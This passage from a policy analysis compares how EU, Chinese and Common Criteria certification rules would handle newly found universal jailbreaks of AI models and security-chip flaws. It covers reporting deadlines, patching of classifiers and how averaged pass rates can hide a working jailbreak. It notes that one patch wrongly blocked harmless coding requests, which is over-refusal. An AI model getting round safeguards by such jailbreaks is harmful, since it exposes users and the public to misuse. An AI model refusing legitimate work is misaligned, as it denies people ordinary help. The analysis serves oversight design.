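| 5 July | A researcher privately reports the new technique | The developer must assess it and address it without delay |
| 6 July | The developer reproduces it, and 600 of 2,000 attempts succeed | The duty to patch continues, but no report is due |
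| 9 July | Account monitoring flags a user who may be using the technique in a cyberattack | The developer must assess the signal without delay |
| 10 July, 15:00 | The developer becomes reasonably certain that the attack is real | The 24-hour and 72-hour clocks start |
| 11 July, 15:00 | The developer sends the early warning | The 24-hour deadline expires |
| 13 July, 15:00 | The developer sends the fuller notification | The 72-hour deadline expires |
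| 20 July | The developer deploys a classifier update | The 14-day clock starts |
| 3 August | The developer sends the final report | The 14-day deadline expires |

The process takes 29 days from the researcher's report, and the jailbreak works for the first 15 of them. The developer meets every reporting deadline, and would also have met them if it had deployed the update on 20 October and sent the final report on 3 November. To penalise the longer delay, a regulator would have to show that the developer could reasonably have acted sooner.

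If the monitoring system had flagged nobody, the developer would not have had to report the jailbreak. The regulator might never have learned that a model it had certified with a failure rate below 1% was failing 30% of the time. For a certification system, this is probably the biggest gap in the copied rule. The regulator could close it by requiring a confidential report when a developer reproduces a serious jailbreak, whether or not criminals have used it.

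The rule would in some ways work better for a hosted AI model than for most software. The developer can search its own logs for signs of exploitation, whereas a company that sells desktop software usually can't see what happens on its customers' computers. The developer can also update its servers for everyone at once, without waiting for users to install a patch.

### How a jailbreak patch differs from a software patch

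A software vulnerability usually comes from a specific mistake that a developer can find and correct. For example, if a program fails to check the length of a password, an attacker can crash it by entering one that is too long. Once the developer adds the check, every attack that depended on its absence fails, including attacks nobody has tried, and another programmer can confirm this by reading the code. Patches sometimes miss part of a flaw, as Apache's first fix for Log4Shell did, and Apache had to release another within days.

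A jailbreak often can't be traced to a faulty line of code that the developer can correct. A classifier learns to recognise harmful requests from examples, so the developer patches it by training it on more of them. The patched classifier may block the reported technique but still miss a reworded version. Nobody can confirm the fix by reading the classifier's weights, so the developer has to test it against more attacks.

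Suppose the example model's patch works as well as those Peng and colleagues tested, so that the reported technique's success rate falls within the limit but modified versions still succeed 2% of the time. If a tester finds this on 27 July, it is unclear whether the developer has fixed the July jailbreak.

One answer is that the variants belong to the same vulnerability, so the developer has not finished addressing it. The final report would still be due on 3 August, because the 14 days start when any mitigating measure is available, even a partial one. The other answer is that each variant is a new vulnerability, so the developer has fixed the first and must start again with the second. It would then owe another report only after criminals had used the variant. A developer that cared more about its statistics than about security could fix a long series of narrowly defined vulnerabilities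 without making the next jailbreak much harder to find.

The Act's disclosure rule also fits jailbreaks poorly. After releasing a security update, a manufacturer must publish information about the vulnerability it fixed, including a description. It may delay publication for security reasons, but only until users have had a chance to install the patch. This suits ordinary software, where users who have installed the patch are usually safe. The developer of a hosted model patches it for everyone on the same day, so the permitted delay would end almost immediately. Publishing details of the jailbreak could then help attackers build variants or try it on other companies' models. A jailbreak rule would need to let developers keep the method confidential for longer while still publishing how serious the jailbreak was and when they blocked it.

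A software patch that adds a missing length check rarely bothers legitimate users, but a broader classifier meant to stop a jailbreak can also block a lot of ordinary work. Anthropic's patch for Fable 5, for example, flagged more harmless coding requests than before. A deadline of a few days would encourage developers to block broadly first and reduce the false alarms later. That may be the right choice during an active attack, but for a minor jailbreak, the disruption could easily do more harm than a few extra days of exposure.

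A regulator could adapt the Act by splitting the response into two stages. The developer would first block the reported technique, which would count as a mitigation and start the 14-day period. The vulnerability would stay open until a sample of modified versions of the technique also fell below the limit. Someone other than the developer should choose the sample, because a developer that knew the test prompts in advance could train its classifier on them.

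## The EU AI Act and its code of practice: duties that continue after release

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to a chatbot mainly through the app that people install, whereas the EU's AI Act covers AI directly. A new jailbreak could matter under two sets of the AI Act's rules. The first is for high-risk systems, meaning AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or border control, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. The second is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude.

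The general-purpose rules, which involve no certificate, apply now. The high-risk rules include certificates that expire, but the robustness requirement behind those certificates does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### High-risk systems: who checks robustness

Article 15, as given on the European Commission's page, requires a high-risk system to be resilient against outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must be able to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks. Article 13 also requires the provider's instructions to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested the system against. But the Act does not say how to measure robustness, so a regulator might have no declared attack success rate to compare with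 later test results.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's current text, under which providers assess their own systems for most of the sensitive uses. Some biometric systems need a notified body (an officially designated independent assessor), and AI in regulated products follows the assessment rules for that product. Many high-risk systems will therefore have no outside certificate to suspend.

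Where a certificate exists, Article 44 limits it to four years for sensitive uses and five years for regulated products. The provider can extend it only after a reassessment. Four years is far too long to wait between jailbreak tests, given that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours.

### Why a new jailbreak does not count as a modification

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. As in the Cyber Resilience Act, this is a change after sale that affects compliance or the intended purpose, but under the AI Act it counts only if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A new jailbreak changes what attackers know but not the system or its purpose, so even one that succeeds 30% of the time would not trigger a new assessment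 under this rule.

A patch is more likely to trigger a new assessment than the jailbreak it fixes. The provider might need one if retraining the model weakened some other protection, but would not need one for leaving the jailbreak unfixed. Providers can reduce this risk by describing in the first assessment how they will update their safeguards, because changes planned there do not trigger a new assessment. A certification system for frontier models could sensibly do the same and approve the update process together with the model.

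### What a new jailbreak does require

Other articles could still require the provider to act. Article 72 requires it to collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to evaluate "continuous compliance". If the provider has reason to think the system does not comply, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the system's certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets.

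These articles imply that a system can stop complying after it has passed, which fits the current-set reading of a robustness limit better than the fixed-set one. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, and one successful attack doesn't prove that the overall level was inappropriate, so a provider could admit that the jailbreak works and still argue that its system complies.

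National authorities can act despite that argument, because Article 82, like the Cyber Resilience Act, lets them order changes to a product that complies but still presents a risk. If a risky system does not comply, Article 79 gives the provider at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, or less if the rules for that type of product set a shorter deadline. This sets a deadline for patching, but it starts only after the authority has evaluated the system and demanded a correction. Fifteen working days, or three weeks, seems feasible for some jailbreaks, since Anthropic had a tested patch for Fable 5 within 18 days of the US order.

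Technical standards could make enforcement harder. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly to allow time for standards, and that following a published standard will create a presumption of compliance. If a standard listed a fixed set of attacks, the example model would keep that presumption after the new technique appeared. Under the Act, an authority that restricts a system must indicate whether a shortcoming in the standard was the reason, and the Commission can then challenge the standard.

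### General-purpose models: Article 55 and the code

Article 55 applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers don't need a regulator's approval before release, but they must carry out adversarial testing, assess and mitigate serious risks from the models' use, and report serious incidents.

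Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Those that don't follow it must show in some other adequate way that they comply. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes the full text of the part that deals with jailbreaks online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that this chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

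The chapter requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)" but does not define "sufficiently". Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must leave a safety margin that allows for factors such as people getting round the safeguards.

A margin on the attack success rate would give the example model little protection. Its 0.3% rate left room for a technique that raised the overall rate to 0.9%, but not for one that succeeded 30% of the time. A more useful margin would be a second layer of protection, such as account monitoring, that still works when the first fails.

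### Whether a new universal jailbreak triggers an update

By the time a model goes on the market, a developer that signs the code must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the developer must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation "has been materially undermined".

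Several of the chapter's examples of such grounds could cover a new jailbreak, although none refers to jailbreaks explicitly. One of the conditions the developer listed might be met, or new findings might suggest that the risk assessment was "materially inaccurate". A near miss also counts, even if it involved another company's similar model. The chapter defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A foiled attack with a jailbroken model would therefore qualify, but a tester's discovery of a jailbreak probably would not.

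Developers must also reassess their whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if their safeguards have become "materially less effective".

A new universal jailbreak would therefore usually trigger an update if the developer had argued that its model was safe because the safeguards were hard to break, but not if the developer had shown that the model could do little harm even without them.

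GPT-5.6 is a harder case because OpenAI launched it after AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round, and the company thinks any model probably has some. If a developer's report already assumes that people will keep finding universal jailbreaks, another one might not undermine the report. Such a report may describe the risk honestly, but a developer could also avoid having to update its report by promising less. The AI Office could limit this by pressing developers to list a concrete condition, such as an outside team finding a universal jailbreak in less than 20 hours.

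When the trigger applies, the developer must repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse the parts that are still valid. It must test its safeguards with "at least state-of-the-art techniques", which presumably include the new jailbreak. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime.

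An analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the full assessment as a step before major deployment decisions, such as a release or a significant update. Under the chapter, a discovery by an outsider can also trigger the assessment even when the model has not changed, a retest that the high-risk rules lack.

### How soon the update is due

The developer should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for it, but the chapter doesn't specify a number of days. Once the developer has approved the update internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. It can take up to 15 more business days if the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The most exact deadlines therefore apply to delivering the finished report, not to the testing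 and patching that come before it.

The rule is stricter for deliberate changes. If a change to the model makes an update necessary, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. A patch that only strengthens the safeguards would rarely require this, because it does not undermine the case for the model's safety, but a new assessment might be needed if the patch also made the model refuse fewer requests of another kind.

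The chapter also requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. One exception covers a model whose capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report, and the example model would probably qualify. If it went on sale on 1 March and a researcher reported the new technique on 5 July, the developer could skip the September update because the model was unchanged. The duty to update would then depend entirely on whether the jailbreak had materially undermined the model's safety case.

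The exception makes sense for tests of what a model can do, since those results should stay the same unless the model changes. It makes much less sense for tests of safeguards, whose results can go out of date within months or even days.

### Reporting incidents and protecting testers

Both sets of rules have firm deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

| What happened | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Code of practice |
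|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the code, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This report must explain the root cause, including how anyone bypassed the safeguards.

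None of these deadlines applies to a jailbreak that has harmed nobody. A developer that discovered a serious but unused jailbreak might therefore first tell the AI Office about it in an updated Model Report, with no fixed date for sending it. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour deadline can start before any harm occurs, because it depends on evidence of exploitation, not damage.

The code makes it more likely that someone will find a new jailbreak. Developers must normally give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. Developers usually cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A longer delay is allowed if publication would materially increase the risk, which presumably covers the details of an unpatched universal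 jailbreak.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU changed the timetable through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The high-risk requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

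The amendments did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. These duties began a year before the Commission could enforce them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million.

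By August 2025, the code's signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In 2026, the European Commission said that most of the relevant developers had signed the code and were implementing it.

The Commission also called technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. No fine or formal order under the new powers appears to be public. The Commission opened an investigation in January into sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, but it used a different law, the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

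### What the Commission could do about a jailbroken model

If a case like Fable 5 arose in the EU, the Commission would have a clearer procedure than the US government had in June. A panel of independent scientists could alert the AI Office to a concrete risk. The Office could then test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. If the tests raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission could request better safeguards. It could also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate.

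The Commission could instead accept commitments from the developer and make them binding. This would resemble the promises Anthropic made to get Fable 5 back on sale, but Article 93 sets out the process in advance. The main drawback is speed, because the AI Office has to consult a board of national representatives before it evaluates a model and would struggle to act within a few hours, as US officials did. A slower decision might have been better, judging by the evidence made public about Fable 5.

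The Commission can fine a developer only if the developer "intentionally or negligently" broke the rules or failed to cooperate, so a successful jailbreak is not enough by itself. A developer would have a strong defence if it had tested thoroughly and responded quickly to a jailbreak it could not have foreseen, but not if it had ignored a credible report for two months.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to check compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Without enough skilled testers, the Office would rely heavily on what developers and outside researchers told it.

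### Whether the duties are too vague to enforce

The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, notes that the Act does not clearly define any of these three terms. Nolte and colleagues also identify legal problems and shortcomings in both sets of robustness rules.

The code could have supplied numbers, because the Act says codes of practice should include key performance indicators "as appropriate". But the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none and said not to expect any in the final version. A regulator that wanted to fine a developer over a jailbreak would therefore have to argue about whether safeguards were "sufficiently" robust with a company that knows the model much better.

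The best reply is that a precise test would soon be out of date. If the code had listed the jailbreaks known in July 2025, a developer could have trained its 2026 models to resist those and passed easily. The chapter defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, so the standard can rise without an amendment. The drafting chairs suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, which is reasonable for a code but too slow for a list of jailbreaks. They also suggested emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office.

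This reply justifies leaving the attack set open, but not the deadlines. A rule requiring developers to retest within 30 days of confirming a universal jailbreak would not go out of date when attackers changed their methods. The AI Office could recommend a deadline like this in its guidance and leave the choice of attacks to its testers.

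## China's test rates for generative AI services

Unlike the EU, China sets minimum pass rates in its tests of generative AI services. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. However, the tests don't have to include any jailbreaks.

The rates come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), a technical document by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation kept the same rates in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

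### The question banks and pass rates

Each provider builds three banks of test questions and draws random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 questions on 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions on 17 risks | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
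| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

Providers should refresh the banks at least once a month. They should also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords for finding prohibited content and refresh it at least once a week.

The 90% rate is firmer than the other numbers because the 2025 standard, *GB/T 45654-2025*, puts it in the main text and puts the bank sizes, refresh intervals and refusal rates in an appendix marked "for reference". TC260-003 only recommended the weekly and monthly intervals, and a provider that missed them could still report that it fully met the requirements. A standards catalogue lists the 2025 standard as recommended, so it isn't mandatory in itself, but providers have a good reason to follow it because it supports the filing process that many services have to go through.

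The 5% cap on refusals stops a provider from passing the other tests with a model that refuses almost everything. A similar cap might have been useful for Fable 5, since Anthropic's patch flagged more harmless coding requests. But China's refusal test wouldn't have measured that problem, because its questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture, gender and health.

Both documents apply the 90% rate to the model's original output, before any further processing. A provider that blocked a new jailbreak with an output filter would therefore presumably not improve its score, even if the filter protected users well. However, testing unfiltered output can reveal weaknesses that filters hide, like the one SecureBio found in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra.

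### Filing and self-assessment

A company must file a generative AI service through the local office of the internet regulator before launch if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, TC260-003 sets the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of the Interim Measures, China's 2023 regulation on generative AI. Under TC260-003, providers must submit their assessment reports when they file.

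The provider can run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it runs the assessment itself, its legal representative must sign the report, along with the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part.

The provider also builds the question banks, so it can write, run and grade its own test. The documents set a minimum number of questions for each risk, so the provider can't skip a risk entirely, but they don't specify how hard the questions must be. The 2025 standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators, who could run harder tests of their own.

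Under TC260-003, a provider that falls short on some requirements can still submit a report. The provider explains what it has done and how it plans to meet the rest, and concludes that the service partially meets the requirements. TC260-003 doesn't specify whether the regulator should accept such a report.

Companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total was 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

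Another 955 apps and features had completed local registration, which is for products that directly call an already filed model. A jailbreak of one filed model could therefore affect many products. Apps already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, which would help a regulator find the affected ones.

### No requirement to test jailbreaks

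Neither document requires jailbreaks in the question banks. The 2025 standard requires the banks to cover every type of content the service produces, such as text and images, and every language it supports, but a provider could meet these requirements with plain questions alone. The duty to refuse also covers only questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal or unhealthy content, and a jailbreak may be much less obvious.

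A separate clause of the 2025 standard requires providers to monitor inputs continuously to prevent adversarial attacks, among other things. The clause sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed. Providers must also suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited content. TC260-003 set the threshold at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each provider choose its own.

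A provider may voluntarily add jailbreaks to its banks, but it has little reason to do so before filing because they would probably lower its score.

### Whether a refreshed bank binds a filed service

The 2025 standard requires a new in-house assessment after "important model updates and upgrades". As under the EU's rules for high-risk systems, a new jailbreak would not trigger one, because it doesn't change the model. A refreshed question bank would not trigger one either, for the same reason.

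But the provider's duties continue after it files. The standard requires it to ensure a rate of at least 90%, with no end date, and to keep monitoring and evaluating the model. If it runs a refreshed bank and the rate falls to 85%, it has found a safety problem that it must deal with promptly, including by training the model further. A refreshed bank therefore probably binds a filed service in principle, but a provider that never runs the new questions on its existing model may never discover the problem.

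The standard does not specify how many days "promptly" allows. Providers of models that run on users' own devices must also fix security vulnerabilities in a timely manner, for example by pushing patches, and keep reminding users who have gone a long time without a major update. These duties have no fixed deadline either.

Neither document specifies when a failing service must go offline, lose its filing or pay a penalty. They prescribe only correction, so an order to suspend or remove a service would have to be based on the Interim Measures or another Chinese law.

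### What a refreshed bank does to the score

Suppose a service gives acceptable answers to 94% of 1,000 sampled questions and passes. The provider then updates its question bank so that 10% of the questions are of a new type, and the service fails half of those.

A new sample of 1,000 would contain about 900 questions of the old types and 100 of the new type. The service would give acceptable answers to about 846 of the old questions (94% of 900) and 50 of the new ones. The total is 896, or 89.6%, so the service would narrowly fail.

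If p is the service's rate on the old questions, its expected rate on the refreshed bank is 0.9p + 0.05. The service therefore needs a rate of at least 94.4% on the old questions to stay above the limit.

| Rate on the old bank | Expected rate on the refreshed bank | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.0% | Fails |
| 94% | 89.6% | Fails |
| 95% | 90.5% | Passes |
| 100% | 95.0% | Passes |

Chance also affects whether a service passes when the result is this close. A service with a true rate of 89.6% would still score 90% or more on about a third of samples. Neither document requires a margin for sampling error or limits how many samples a provider may draw.

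The refusal test is stricter. Suppose a tenth of the refusal bank were questions of a new type that the model refused only half the time. If the model refused every old question, it would score exactly 95%. It would not pass if it failed to refuse even one old question.

Averaging can hide a new jailbreak here too, as it could under the example model's 1% limit. A service that handled every old question correctly could fail every question of the new type and still pass the test, as long as the new type made up no more than 10% of the sample. The example model's new jailbreak succeeds 30% of the time, so the model would fail the test only if more than about a third of all questions used that jailbreak.

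### A regime built for content control

China designed these tests mainly to control the content that AI services give the public. The list of 31 risks starts with violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting separatism or harming the country's image. It also covers discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and violations of people's rights, including privacy and reputation.

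The list includes the promotion of terrorism and violence, but it has no category for help with cyberattacks or weapons. TC260-003 mentions malware, biological weapons and chemical weapons only in a general clause that tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks. The 2025 standard does not repeat the clause.

An average score is reasonable for content control. If a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to one in twenty sensitive questions, the harm depends largely on how many people ask such questions. A jailbreak is different because an attacker can look for the one technique that works and use it every time.

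To adapt China's system to jailbreaks, a regulator would need to add known jailbreaks to the question banks, have someone other than the developer choose them, and set a limit for each technique. The cap on wrongly refused questions would be worth keeping.

### How well Chinese models resist jailbreaks

Researchers have compared Chinese-developed models' results on plain questions with their results under attack, but they did not necessarily test the versions and filters that companies had filed.

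Chinese models did well in a test based closely on the official rules. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) assessed 20 models against TC260-003, using Chinese-language questions and AI judges. On plain questions, 97.0% of the Chinese models' answers were acceptable, compared with 88.6% for the other models. Under the stronger of two jailbreak variants, the rates fell to 90.6% for the Chinese models and 61.4% for the others.

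The Chinese average stayed just above 90%, so some models may well have fallen below 90%. The researchers also made the same changes to the prompts for every model, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

*ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gaps in tests of models for use in education. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Refusal of plain requests it should decline | Score on jailbreak-style prompts |
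|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 99.0% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.0% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.7% | 43.0% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 61.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5% | 100% |

If these had been the official refusal questions, GLM-5.1 would have passed and Doubao would have failed badly, although Doubao did much better against jailbreaks. GPT-5.4's refusal rate was low partly because some questions concerned content that is sensitive specifically in China. The jailbreak test used only 100 prompts, mostly relevant to education, so a perfect score doesn't mean a model would resist new attacks.

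Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used a more persistent attacker. Their automated search made up to 64 attempts to get each model to help with authoritarian political requests it had refused. It succeeded with 74.5% of the requests that Chinese models had first refused in English. Across all ten models tested, those that refused more often were not noticeably harder to jailbreak. These results, which Liu and colleagues call preliminary, fit the pattern in ELBench.

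Their other experiments show that even the refusal rate can be hard to measure. When they asked Chinese models for help with lawful political activities, the models deflected 23% of requests in Chinese and 2% in English, for example by directing the user to official channels. A model's score on China's 95% test could therefore depend on whether the assessor counts a deflection as a refusal.

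## Certified security chips that were broken years later

Security chips hold secret keys inside identity cards, passports and computers. Laboratories have evaluated them under an international standard called Common Criteria since about 2000, so they have a much longer record than China's pass rates for AI services, which are only a few years old. In 2017 and 2024, researchers published attacks on certified chips made by the German company Infineon. Both attacks used flaws that had been in the chips for years.

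### ROCA: weak keys on identity cards

Infineon supplied its chips with software that generated keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the two secret prime numbers behind a public key. Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which made them much easier to find. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) estimates that breaking one of these keys at the common length of 2048 bits would cost $20,000 to $40,000 in computing time. An attacker would need only the public key, not physical access to the chip.

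Some of the affected chips had Common Criteria certificates at EAL5+, on a scale that runs up to EAL7. Others had passed FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic products. The flaw dated back to at least 2012. The researchers found it by statistically analyzing a large number of keys generated on smart cards, without taking a chip apart. They told Infineon on 1 February 2017 and published in October.

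Estonia, which used the chips in its national identity cards, learned of the problem late. The researchers told its authorities on 30 August, according to *Important information for ID-card users*, a notice from the Estonian bank LHV. An Austrian health-card provider had already sent a warning to all EU members in June. But Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) explain in *sec-certs* that the warning named a company that built products on the chips rather than Infineon, so Estonia did not realise that its cards were affected. Estonia's former president said that neither Infineon nor the card manufacturer, Gemalto, had told the country, according to IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president*.

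In early November, the Estonian police suspended the digital certificates on 760,000 cards, although there was no known case of a cracked card. These certificates, which let people log in to services and sign documents, are separate from the chip's Common Criteria certificate. Before the suspension, the police had said that a single cracked card would oblige them to revoke the certificates on every affected card, according to the newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna.

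Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) and its partners wrote a software update that let people keep their cards. About 330,000 cards had the update within a month or so (RIA, *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis*, 2017). By the end of March 2018 the total was 494,000, or 95% of the cards used electronically (RIA, *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed*, 2018). The government revoked the certificates on almost 300,000 others, but those cards remained valid as identity and travel documents.

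Janovsky and colleagues traced the flaw to two Common Criteria chip certificates from 2012. They found that outsiders cannot tell whether an authority withdrew a certificate early or had given it a short validity period, so it is hard to know what happened to these two. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, issued further certificates for one of the two chips until 2020.

### EUCLEAK: a flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

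The second flaw was in the part of Infineon's software that signs data using elliptic-curve cryptography, an alternative to RSA. The time taken by one step of the calculation varied slightly with a secret number. Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* that an attacker could measure a chip's electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, work out the secret key and clone the device. He demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to accounts.

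The ROCA researchers had suggested elliptic-curve keys as one way to avoid their attack. This was still good advice, because EUCLEAK is much harder to carry out. The attacker needs physical access to the device, often the victim's password, and equipment that Roche estimates would cost about €10,000.

Most of the affected chips were certified at AVA_VAN 5, the highest Common Criteria level for resistance to attack, and the rest at AVA_VAN 4. Roche counts about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, none of which caught the flaw. Five of these were for the chip that the BSI kept certifying after ROCA, so at least one evaluation missed the second flaw after the first became public.

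If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 5% chance of catching the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been only about 2%. The evaluations were probably far from independent, since laboratories can reuse earlier results that still apply. Repeating an evaluation works well for checking a product against known attacks, but it may find few new ones if the laboratory looks in the same places. Roche found the flaw in a project that ran for two years with long breaks, starting with a similar card that let him load keys he had chosen.

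Roche told the companies in April 2024, and Infineon had a working patch just over three months later. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's software with its own and began shipping unaffected keys in May. Yubico does not allow firmware updates on its keys, so older ones remain vulnerable. Its *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the problem as moderate and offers no replacement programme. Roche says most affected chips cannot receive the patch once in use, but he advises people to keep using their keys because an affected key is still safer than none.

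When Roche published in September, the patched software had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation, as far as he knew. *EUCLEAK*, from heise online, reported that the BSI later issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with updated software. It reported no withdrawals of old certificates. The BSI said that some products could be updated and that customers might have to manage the risk from other products.

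### Common Criteria: one version at one date

Under Common Criteria, a manufacturer lists the security claims for a specific product, an independent laboratory checks them, and a national body issues the certificate. The certificate covers only the configuration the laboratory evaluated. The manufacturer can make minor changes through a maintenance procedure, but major changes need a re-evaluation. A separate procedure, called reassessment, checks an unchanged product against newer attacks.

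The certificate records that, at the time, a laboratory found no weakness that an attacker of a given strength could exploit, so a later attack doesn't make it false. This is close to reading a robustness limit as covering only a fixed set of attacks, except that the laboratory also searches for new weaknesses itself.

Janovsky and colleagues matched more than 5,000 security certificates with a public vulnerability database and found that researchers or manufacturers had disclosed 59% of the matching vulnerabilities after the certification date. Products seldom seem to lose their certificates because of such disclosures. Of the 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, only two belonged to products with a known vulnerability. However, the database lists very few smart card flaws, so these figures are weak evidence about chips like Infineon's.

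Maintenance can also be slow or superficial. In one case, the manufacturer took three years after certification to fix three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was certified. In another case, the manufacturer changed the instructions so that a vulnerable feature would stay switched off. Several manufacturers argued that a vulnerability was outside the certified part of the product, and gave their reasons only in unpublished documents.

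### EUCC: duties after the certificate

The EU's own certification scheme, EUCC, is based on Common Criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which has applied since February 2025, bans self-assessment under the scheme and sets duties that last as long as the certificate.

| Matter | Period |
|---|---|
| Life of a certificate | At most 5 years, unless the national authority approves more |
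| Analysing a possible vulnerability | No fixed period; it depends on how exploitable and critical the vulnerability is |
| Remedying a breach of the holder's duties | At most 30 days |
| Suspending a certificate | At most 42 days, which the national authority can extend to a total of 1 year |
| Reporting or submitting a patch made under a certified patch procedure | 5 working days |

When a certificate holder learns of a possible vulnerability, it must work out whether an attacker of the strength the certificate covers could exploit it. Under Common Criteria, a vulnerability is "residual" if only a stronger attacker could do so. In that case the certificate remains in place, but the holder must keep monitoring the vulnerability. Otherwise, the holder must propose a fix, and the certification body then reviews the certificate. If no fix is possible, the certificate must be withdrawn.

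This is similar to a robustness limit expressed in hours of expert effort. Suppose the example model's certificate covered attackers who spend up to 20 hours looking for a jailbreak. A jailbreak that took six hours to find would count against the certificate, while one that took 200 hours would be residual. But once someone publishes the 200-hour jailbreak, others may be able to copy it in minutes. An AI scheme would therefore also have to score the effort of using a known jailbreak, as Anthropic's CJS scale does.

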